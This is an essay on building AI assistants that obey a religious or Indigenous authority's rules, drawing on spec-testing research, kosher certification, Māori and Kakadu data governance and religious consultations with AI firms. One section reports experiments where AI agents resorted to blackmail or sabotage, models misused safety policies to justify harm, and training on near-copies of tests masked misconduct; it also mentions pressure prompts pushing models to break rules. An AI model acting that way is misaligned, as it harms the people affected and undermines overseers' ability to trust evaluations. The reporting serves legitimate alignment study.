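Builders also need to test whether the model still follows the rules when a user pushes it to break them. Rhodes and Singer used four prompts for each rule: a direct request, a request inside a longer scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to push the model into breaking the rule. GPT-4o scored 0.21 lower under pressure than on the direct request, while the scores of two Claude models did not fall. A firm that tested only requests without this pressure would have missed the difference.

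### Specifications that look clear

A specification can pass all these tests and still leave the assistant a lot of freedom. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Thinking Machines and other organisations measured that freedom in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They took 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations and had models write requests that each set two of these values against each other. Twelve models answered the requests, and a model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). The answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests.

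The researchers next checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Three models acted as judges, including o3, one of the five being tested. All five tested models failed on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, and on 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. Any two judges reached the same verdict only 68% to 77% of the time.

One disagreement between the judges concerned religion. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. One judge accepted the curriculum because it contained no falsehoods. Another held that omitting established theories violated the requirement to be accurate. Both had read the same document, and a religious community would care very much which judge was right.

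In another case, a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence. Every OpenAI model refused, but some offered safety advice and others offered nothing. The judges passed both kinds of answer despite this important difference. A rule that only requires the system to "refuse personal conversation" would likewise permit both a curt refusal and one that tells the employee whom to call.

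The researchers designed the requests to create conflicts, so the figures don't show how often ordinary users encounter such conflicts. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) adds that models may disagree because of their training rather than a fault in the text.

Researchers split the text of the Model Spec into 405 rules and had a model look for pairs that no answer could satisfy together. It reported 13 conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five. For example, one rule is that the assistant should change only what the user asked it to, and another is that code should run. If a user wants only comments added to code that contains a syntax error, the assistant must break one of these rules. Each confirmed conflict cost about $11 to find, so a firm could easily afford to check its own specification this way.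 The check would miss a rule that the rabbi never made if it was consistent with all the others.

### Reading AI principles as statutes

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, borrowed some of the methods courts use to apply general rules to unexpected cases. They adapted 56 principles from an early constitution for Claude and asked five models whether real chatbot replies complied with each one. For 20 of the principles, at least one model dissented in more than half of the cases.

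He and colleagues then told all five models to use the same method of interpretation. One method kept to the narrow meaning of the words, another followed the rule's broader purpose, and ten came from more specific legal conventions. On the five principles they tested, the models usually disagreed less with each other when given a shared method. Without one, the models tended towards broad readings.

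For the office assistant, a broad reading of "not for conversation" might block a long negotiation with a supplier, while a narrow one might allow gossip by email. The firm could ask the rabbi whether the rule covers only what it names. It shouldn't choose a way of reading the rule itself just because that makes the models agree, since the community's law should settle how to read a ruling.

He and colleagues also had a model reword the principles. It changed a rule that answers must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty into a rule that answers must not "promote or condone" them. The researchers' measure of disagreement fell from 0.27 to 0.03, and most of the seven people who reviewed the change saw no substantial shift in meaning. But a reply about holiday plans plainly satisfies the new rule and arguably not the old one, so part of the improvement may have come from the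 new rule requiring less. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may still depart from what the rulemaker intended. The authority should therefore see any rule that the firm has reworded.

### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

A firm that trains its own model on examples resembling its tests may improve the model's behavior only modestly unless the examples include ethical reasoning. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested an older Claude model on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal through blackmail or sabotage. When they trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, its rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

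Training on a much smaller set, in which the model advised users about their own dilemmas, worked as well on those tests as training on near-copies of them, and better on a broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on near-copies of a test makes misconduct harder to detect without greatly reducing it outside the test. That is the best reason to keep the held-back rulings away from whoever prepares the training data.

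The reasons a model is given also determine what it learns from ambiguous examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of a small model on documents explaining certain tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents explained these tastes by affordability, and the other's by loyalty to America. They then trained both copies on identical statements of those tastes. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

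Li and colleagues also compared a specification of five bare rules with longer versions that added either reasons for the rules or detailed subrules. Both additions reduced misconduct in new situations. With the bare rules, one model misused its own safety policy to justify harm in 20% of cases. Subrules reduced this to 12%, and reasons to 2%.

These experiments concerned misconduct by AI agents, not religious rulings, but they strengthen the case for asking the rabbi why. They also show the danger of guessing the reason. If the firm wrongly explains the ban on chat as a way to save working time, the model may learn to allow chat during lunch.

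Training may not carry over to new tasks even when the material looks suitable. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that behave well. The model improved on questions resembling those documents, but on realistic agent tasks it did no better than one trained on stories of AIs behaving badly. Unlike Li and colleagues' documents, these did not explain a particular specification, which may account for some of the difference in results.

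### What kosher food certification can teach

Kosher certifiers have supervised modern food factories on behalf of distant rabbis for about a century, and few people who eat the food will ever meet the rabbi who approved it. Lytton, in *History of the Kosher Food Industry*, counts more than 10,000 American companies making over 135,000 kosher products.

Kosher certification was once notoriously bad. The Jerusalem Post recounts that in 1914 a group of poultry distributors paid for the murder of Bernard Baff, a kosher chicken retailer who had testified against them in a price-fixing case. *Kosher* (Lytton, 2013) credits the later reform to independent agencies with common standards, professional training and internal checks. More than 300 private certifiers now operate.

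An agency sends inspectors into the factory, often without warning. Its contract lists the approved ingredients and suppliers, and the company must ask before changing them. The agency also owns the mark on the packet, so it can make a company remove the mark for breaking the contract.

Food Safety News (2013) reports that agencies certifying finished products scrutinise those certifying the ingredients, because careless work on an ingredient damages their own reputation. The agency that certifies a biscuit, for example, relies on whoever certified the emulsifier in it. Shoppers also help by passing on warnings about mislabelled food, according to The Regulatory Review's *Could Kosher Certification Improve Food Safety and Nutritional Labeling?* (2013).

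The food companies pay for all this, as Islamic banks pay their religious boards. Lytton argues that competition keeps kosher agencies careful, because an agency caught lowering its standards loses the trust that makes its mark worth buying. But according to WHYY, he thinks private certification failed for financial products because the sellers paid for it and could influence the result. Informed, suspicious customers seem to be much of the reason kosher certification works better.

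Much of this could carry over to the office assistant:

| Kosher food | Office assistant |
|---|---|
| Inspectors arrive unannounced | Testers use ordinary accounts that the firm can't identify |
| The contract lists approved ingredients | The contract lists the model version, system instructions and filters |
| The agency can withdraw its mark | The committee can withdraw a mark that shows the approved version and date |
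| Agencies examine each other's work | A second certifier repeats some of the tests |

The contract would bind the firm that configures the assistant. A large model developer is unlikely to admit inspectors for one small community, so the firm must limit its promises to what it controls.

Other parts of factory inspection do not carry over to AI. A factory that changes its recipe has to order new ingredients, which an inspector can see, but a developer can change a model overnight without any such visible sign. A biscuit made tomorrow will also be much like today's, while an assistant writes a new answer every time.

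Privacy is a harder problem. An inspector who reads the bookkeeper's conversations may learn about her marriage, a risk that doesn't arise when watching a production line. Test accounts avoid this, and the firm can add counts of refusals and referrals, or conversations that users agree to share. None of these gives as complete a view as watching the production line. Users also find it harder to compare notes than shoppers who have all seen the same packet, because each user sees only their own conversation.

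Competition may be missing as well, as it largely is among the committees that approve kosher phones.

### Running the assistant while the rule is in doubt

The firm will usually have to launch with some questions unanswered. It can limit the resulting harm with rules for referral, expiry and appeal. The suggestions below follow from the evidence above but aren't an established procedure.

The assistant should refer unclear cases to a named person, such as the committee's secretary, and the firm should also name a deputy. Until one of them replies, the assistant can use the default that the firm chose by weighing the harm each mistake would do, but in an emergency it should never wait for a reply.

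The firm needs to test whether the assistant recognises an unclear case. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) took 5,314 multiple-choice questions about American court decisions, removed the right answer from 1,670 of them and added the option "none of these". The firm could adapt this design by deleting one rule from a copy of the specification and checking whether the assistant refers the cases that the rule used to settle.

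Every referral should go into a log as a possible question for the rabbi. If the assistant refers ten of 1,000 messages a day, the secretary can probably settle most of them from existing rulings, and the firm can save the few that keep recurring for its next letter. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes law as growing more complete in a similar way, as courts settle real disputes and precedents accumulate. The log should leave out names and private details, and it should mark the secretary's answers as provisional because he is not the authority.

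The log must record how each case ended, especially if the assistant will consult it. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) gave six Claude and GPT models past cases with no recorded outcome. All six approved fewer requests after seeing cases that deserved approval than after seeing cases that deserved denial.

Approval should expire when the model, the instructions or the filter changes, because a new version may comply less well than the old one. In OpenAI's compliance scores, a newer model scored slightly below an older one. The firm can rerun its tests against the specification without troubling the rabbi, and write to him only about the kinds of change it promised to report. If the new version fails and the old one is no longer available, the firm could offer only fixed forms for translations and payment reminders until it repairs the fault.

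Users also need a way to contest a refusal, which callers to the blocked helplines largely lacked. Each refusal should include the rule applied, the reviewer and the deadline for review. If the reviewer finds that the assistant misapplied the rule, the firm fixes the assistant. If the specification may have misstated the ruling, the question goes to the committee. If the assistant and the specification are both correct and the user disagrees with the rabbi, the firm should say so plainly and leave the matter to them.

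Appeals will mostly reveal wrongful refusals, as complaints about Haredi filters do. The firm should therefore keep testing the assistant with conversations it ought to refuse, even in months when nobody appeals.

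## When silence is a refusal, and who may speak instead

The firm's tests and appeals all assume that the rabbi is willing to have the assistant built, but an authority that never answers may be refusing. A builder therefore has to work out why it has heard nothing before it looks for somebody else to ask.

### Four reasons for saying nothing

| Reason for silence | Evidence for it | What the builder can do |
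|---|---|---|
| The authority cannot answer | The letter was in the wrong language, the law forbids advice, or taking part costs too much | Remove the obstacle, or work from published decisions |
| The authority does not care | It answers questions on other subjects and has never ruled on similar products | Follow the published norms, without claiming approval |
| The authority has delegated the matter | It publicly appointed a body to decide, or accepts that body's decisions | Ask the delegate, and ask for proof of the appointment |
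| The authority refuses | It understood the question, could have answered, and has turned down similar requests | Stop whatever needs its consent |

Outsiders can easily mistake a community's inability to take part for indifference. According to the Mongabay commentary *AI-centered conservation efforts* (2026), Indigenous delegates to the COP30 climate summit did not get the entry badges they had been promised, and travel and lodging costs kept many others away.

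All four reasons can produce silence, so silence alone is weak evidence for any of them. Suppose the firm in the office-assistant case considers the four equally likely before it writes to the rabbi. It guesses that he would leave the letter unanswered 95% of the time if he couldn't reply, 90% if he didn't care, 50% if he had delegated the matter and 90% if he refused. When no reply comes, the probability of refusal rises only from 25% to 28%.

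The firm sends a second letter in Yiddish, through a visitor he trusts, saying that a one-word reply would be enough. It estimates the chance of a second silence under each of the four explanations at 30%, 60%, 30% and 90%. If he is silent again, the probability of refusal rises to 45%, and the probability that he couldn't answer falls from 29% to 16%. The firm would have learned much less by posting the first letter again, because whatever prevented the first reply would probably prevent the second.

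These percentages are guesses, but they suggest changing the route once and then stopping, because a third letter would pressure him if he has refused. At a 45% chance of refusal, the firm should act as if he had refused, unless stopping by mistake would do nearly as much harm as going ahead against his will.

### Refusal as a considered position

Indigenous scholars who study research have written some of the most careful work on refusal. *On Ethnographic Refusal* (2007) draws on interviews by Audra Simpson, an anthropologist and a Mohawk of Kahnawà:ke, near Montreal, with people there about who counts as a member of the community. Some would not say things that both they and Simpson knew, and she left out of her writing material that outsiders could use against the community's claims. In both cases, people stayed silent where they thought an outsider's right to know ended.

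In *R-Words: Refusing Research* (2014), Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argue that universities do not deserve some kinds of knowledge, and that research may not be what a community needs. They object especially to researchers who collect stories of a community's pain. They also see refusal as a way to turn attention back to the institution that asked. A builder who hears "no" should consider whether the community objects to the product, the use of its knowledge, or the builder.

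Indigenous organisations have developed principles that give communities the right to make decisions about their data. First Nations in Canada began work on OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession) in 1998. Possession matters because a community that holds its own records can enforce the other three. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019. They complement earlier principles for open data, which concern how easily other people can find and reuse data.

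Under either set, a builder needs the community's agreement, so the 45% in the example would be irrelevant. But the principles are not generally law, and they depend on funders, ethics boards and contracts for enforcement. They also leave each community to decide who speaks for it.

A refusal clearly rules out training a system on the community's private recordings or advertising it as approved. It less clearly rules out a general product that members might use. The Skver rabbis' letter told their followers to avoid AI, and it would be odd to read it as a demand that OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT from everyone else. A developer can still respect the ban by making its service easy to block.

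### Elders, drones and magpie geese in Kakadu

In Kakadu National Park, in northern Australia, the people with authority over the land helped build an AI system and set its terms. Parks Australia manages the park jointly with its Traditional Owners, the Aboriginal people who have customary responsibility for particular areas and are known as Bininj in the north and Mungguy in the south. *Using Bininj/Mungguy indicators to monitor the health of Country* (Robinson, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes the project. "Country" here means the land together with its people, species and law.

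The first trial was about para grass, which The Canberra Times' *Microsoft teams up with Kakadu's owners* says arrived in the 1960s as feed for cattle and buffalo. Magpie geese, an important food, leave wetlands where the grass takes over. The national science agency CSIRO explains that the grass also hides crocodiles from people on foot. The team had spent 18 months finding out which subjects Traditional Owners wanted studied, according to CIO's *CSIRO, Microsoft project combines AI with Indigenous knowledge to protect national parks*.

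A steering committee of Elders from all of Kakadu's clans chose the priority sites and issues. At each site, committee members from the relevant clans worked with local Elders and directed the fieldwork, so the committee did not speak for a place without the people responsible for it. Indigenous rangers directed the drone flights, according to Resilient Landscapes Hub's *AI transforms Kakadu management*, and Microsoft supported the AI work.

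The AI had the narrow job of turning thousands of drone photographs into counts of magpie geese and measurements of para grass. A dashboard showed these figures beside the Traditional Owners' ratings of five subjects, from 1 (unhealthy) to 5 (healthy). One subject was whether Elders and young people were sharing knowledge on Country.

After the weed control at the Nardab floodplain, people rated both Country and knowledge sharing as healthy, but still chose to do more to share knowledge because they considered it critical to the wetland's health. A program that raised an alarm only when the goose count fell would have missed that choice.

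The Traditional Owners also objected that a drone operator might see restricted sacred sites, including sites restricted by gender, and that sensitive information might end up in an open database. They worried about losing their place in decisions about Country. One accepted the equipment on condition that the team "make sure you bring TOs" (Traditional Owners) when setting it up, so that the Owners would still be there learning.

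Indigenous people decide when anyone should use the technology, under protocols they agreed with the researchers. The protocols also provide for training them and their young people to use it. The model's code is public, but several layers of privacy protect images taken at sacred sites.

Robinson and colleagues report that the project employed and engaged more than 30 Bininj/Mungguy co-researchers, and that regular reviews let the partners agree quickly how to deal with problems. The Canberra Times reported that goose numbers rose from 50 to 1,800 in a year. The increase is some evidence that the weed control worked, but it doesn't show what the AI contributed.

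The favourable account of the partnership comes from the partners themselves. Its second author, Maria Lee, is a Traditional Owner who once chaired the park's board. This makes the report less independent, but better evidence of what Traditional Owners thought than an outsider's summary would be. *Indigenous-led research strategy unveiled to guide Kakadu's future* (Brennan, 2025) reports that in 2025 the park got its first Indigenous-led research strategy, which sets priorities for ten years.

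Counting geese is much easier than judging whether a conversation breaks a religious rule. The Elders also wanted to take part, so the firm cannot use the same arrangement with a rabbi who will not meet with it.

### A licence for the Māori language

A community can also build the system itself. Te Hiku Media, in the far north of New Zealand, belongs to five Māori iwi, or tribes (media release published by RNZ, 2024). It used decades of radio archives and new recordings to build software that transcribes spoken Māori. *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) gives the software's accuracy as 92%, higher than that of similar attempts by large technology companies. Some big companies tried to buy the rights, but Te Hiku refused, according to *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* (Gazibara).

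Te Hiku Media bases its terms on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship. Its *Kaitiakitanga License* makes it the guardian of recordings that people share through its pronunciation app. It may use them to improve its models, but only for purposes that fit Māori values and customs and support the language. The terms for its transcription tool forbid using it to build Māori datasets or language models. Te Hiku gives priority to requests from Indigenous communities and those committed to supporting them, according to its *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*.

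OpenAI trained its speech model Whisper on web audio in many languages, including Māori. Te Hiku's licence could not prevent this because a licence binds only the people who accept it.

Te Hiku comes close to being both an authority and a builder. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, also chairs the assembly of one of the five tribes (Harley, 2025, *Teaching the machines to speak*). But its standing on language data does not extend to every Māori custom, so a firm with a question about burial rites would need to ask somebody else.

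### Religious thinkers at AI companies

AI companies have also sought moral advice from religious people who are willing to meet them. In late March 2026 Anthropic invited about 15 Christians from Catholic and Protestant churches, universities and business to its headquarters for two days, according to The Washington Post's *Can a chatbot have a soul?* (2026). They discussed how Claude should respond to people who were grieving or at risk of self-harm, how it should view its own shutdown, and whether it could be a "child of God". Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that one participant was invited through a friend of a friend.

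About a month later, Anthropic and OpenAI attended a roundtable in New York with Hindu, Baha'i, Sikh, Greek Orthodox and Mormon organisations, among others. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) reports that the organisers hoped to agree on shared principles for companies to follow. Anthropic reported in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) that it had talked with people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups and was not trying to align its models with any one tradition.

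A scholar of a tradition has no authority over it, but some of the people Anthropic consulted hold religious office. Brendan McGuire is a Catholic priest. *Anthropic consults Hindu monk to discuss AI ethics* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Swami Sarvapriyananda, who visited twice, leads the Vedanta Society of New York. But an office gives authority only over certain people and subjects. A parish priest cannot speak for his bishop, and the swami cannot settle how an AI should describe caste to Hindus in Bangladesh.

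American Catholic bishops, who have authority to teach in their dioceses, formed an AI task force and met technology leaders in September, according to *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns* (Christian, 2026). The Mormon church had already stated its position in its handbook, which allows AI as a tool for learning and teaching but not as a replacement for divine inspiration. A builder can rely on that text more safely than on a representative's remarks at a roundtable.

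The advice can also conflict. Greg Cootsona, a Presbyterian minister who attended in March, describes one example in AI and Faith's *Near the Room Where it Happens*. A Catholic had told Anthropic that Claude could remind a despairing user that they are a child of God and can repent. A Buddhist had said that the problem was attachment and that people have no soul. Somebody suggested training Claude to integrate both views, and Cootsona wondered how anyone could do it.

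Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objects to the assumption behind such efforts that religion is a rule book. He told Fauria (2026), in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*, that people conventionally think of it this way. That idea fits religions based on scripture, in practice the Abrahamic ones, such as Judaism, Christianity and Islam. A company that expects to extract moral principles from every religion therefore risks favouring those traditions and distorting others, especially those whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics.

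This is less of a problem for the office assistant, because the rabbi issues rules. It would be a serious problem in Kakadu, where Traditional Owners assessed a site by going there together, because a list of principles would leave out that practice.

Outsiders cannot easily tell what the companies have done with the advice. Anthropic describes one experiment that followed a session on how mentors can act as an external conscience. The company gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments, and misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. Anthropic does not yet know how much of the effect came from pausing to use the tool rather than from the reminder. The tool helps a model keep to the values it already has, but it doesn't determine whose values those should be.

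Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects that such conversations assume companies will build these systems, according to the Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. People who refuse AI altogether are unlikely to attend, so a builder could go to every meeting without hearing a refusal.

### Asking the members

A builder can also ask ordinary members. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes *moral graph elicitation*, a method for consulting large groups. A chatbot shows participants a question someone might ask an AI, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. It interviews them about what matters in answering it and summarises each person's view on a "values card". Participants then compare two cards and say which value is wiser for that situation. Each judgement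 links a value to a wiser one, and these links form the *moral graph*, in which the values people consider wisest rank highest.

In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked at the top, although nobody had labelled these women experts. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph for later work.

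The method deliberately looks for personal values instead of rules, so it suits a community with a binding authority poorly. One of the paper's examples of a rule is "Follow the word of the religious leader." The corresponding value is helping the person find people in their life with more wisdom and experience. An assistant acting on this value might suggest that the girl talk to her grandmother instead of her religious leader. In the rabbi's community, the method could turn an obligation to obey him into a general respect for experience.

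In 2025 Edelman, Lowe, Klingefjord and others published *Full-Stack Alignment*, which argues that institutions as well as AI systems need richer descriptions of what people value. It is a position paper, so it doesn't test whether the method would work in a community like the rabbi's.

A survey can establish what members use the assistant for, which refusals cause them trouble and whom they accept as their authority. The last of these helps if two rabbis claim the same followers. But finding that 70% of shopkeepers think chatting is harmless would not show the firm what the rabbi meant.

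Members' views can matter under the community's own law, though. Under a Talmudic principle, rabbis should not impose a decree that most of the public cannot live with. If a survey showed that most users could not do their jobs under the rule, the firm would have a good reason to write to the rabbi again, but he would still decide whether to relax it.

Surveys of closed communities can also mislead because dissenters may be more willing to talk to outsiders. Suppose 10% of members disagree with the rabbi. If half of them answer the survey but only 5% of the other members do, dissenters would make up 53% of the answers.

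### When members need what the authority forbids

Political philosophers have long argued over how far a liberal state should let minority groups govern their own members. In 1992 Chandran Kukathas argued that the state should not interfere as long as members are free to leave. An AI builder has in some ways a stronger reason to defer, since nobody elected it and it knows the community mostly at second hand. Outsiders who overrode Indigenous authorities, supposedly for the good of Indigenous people, have often done terrible harm. A firm that quietly softens the rabbi's rule also deceives customers who chose the assistant because it follows him.

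Susan Moller Okin objected that men usually lead such groups, and that girls raised to obey them may have little real chance to leave. Haredi parents whose child could lose a school place over a phone number are not entirely free either. Deferring to an authority also assumes that the authority made the decision, but no known ruling by a senior rabbi settled which helplines to block.

The argument for minimum protections that no authority can remove is that some harms are too serious and urgent for help to depend on anyone's permission. A person in immediate danger cannot wait for an appeal or move to another community. Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes such protections. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, and refer them to emergency services if a life is at risk, even if the business deploying it instructs otherwise. An assistant for a closed community should also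 promise not to report users' questions to the authority.

The main objection is that outsiders set the safety floor. The people who run a crisis line have their own views about family and faith, and some rabbis prefer to deal with abuse inside the community. A developer that can overrule the authority on safety grounds may also describe ordinary disagreements as safety problems. It might decide, for example, that a student whose rabbis forbid army service needs protection from them.

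The firm can partly answer this by keeping the floor short and showing it to the committee before anyone signs a contract. The rabbi can still reject the assistant, but he cannot have a version that withholds an emergency number. The firm can also list a helpline the community trusts first, if somebody answers it at night.

In 1995, Will Kymlicka distinguished *external protections*, which shield a group from the decisions of the wider society, from *internal restrictions*, which limit what its own members can do. He generally supports the former and opposes the latter. The distinction helps explain why a refusal to sell like Te Hiku's, which protects Māori from outsiders, deserves more deference than a block on a crisis line, which restricts Haredi callers. But it is too blunt to be the firm's whole policy. The rabbi's ban on idle chat is also an internal restriction, and many adults choose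 a filter because they want such limits.

The floor also doesn't settle what to do when a student who is in no danger asks about leaving the community. An assistant sold as following the rabbi's rules should decline to discuss it and say that a community rule is the reason, so the student knows to look for an answer elsewhere. It should not tell anyone that he asked.
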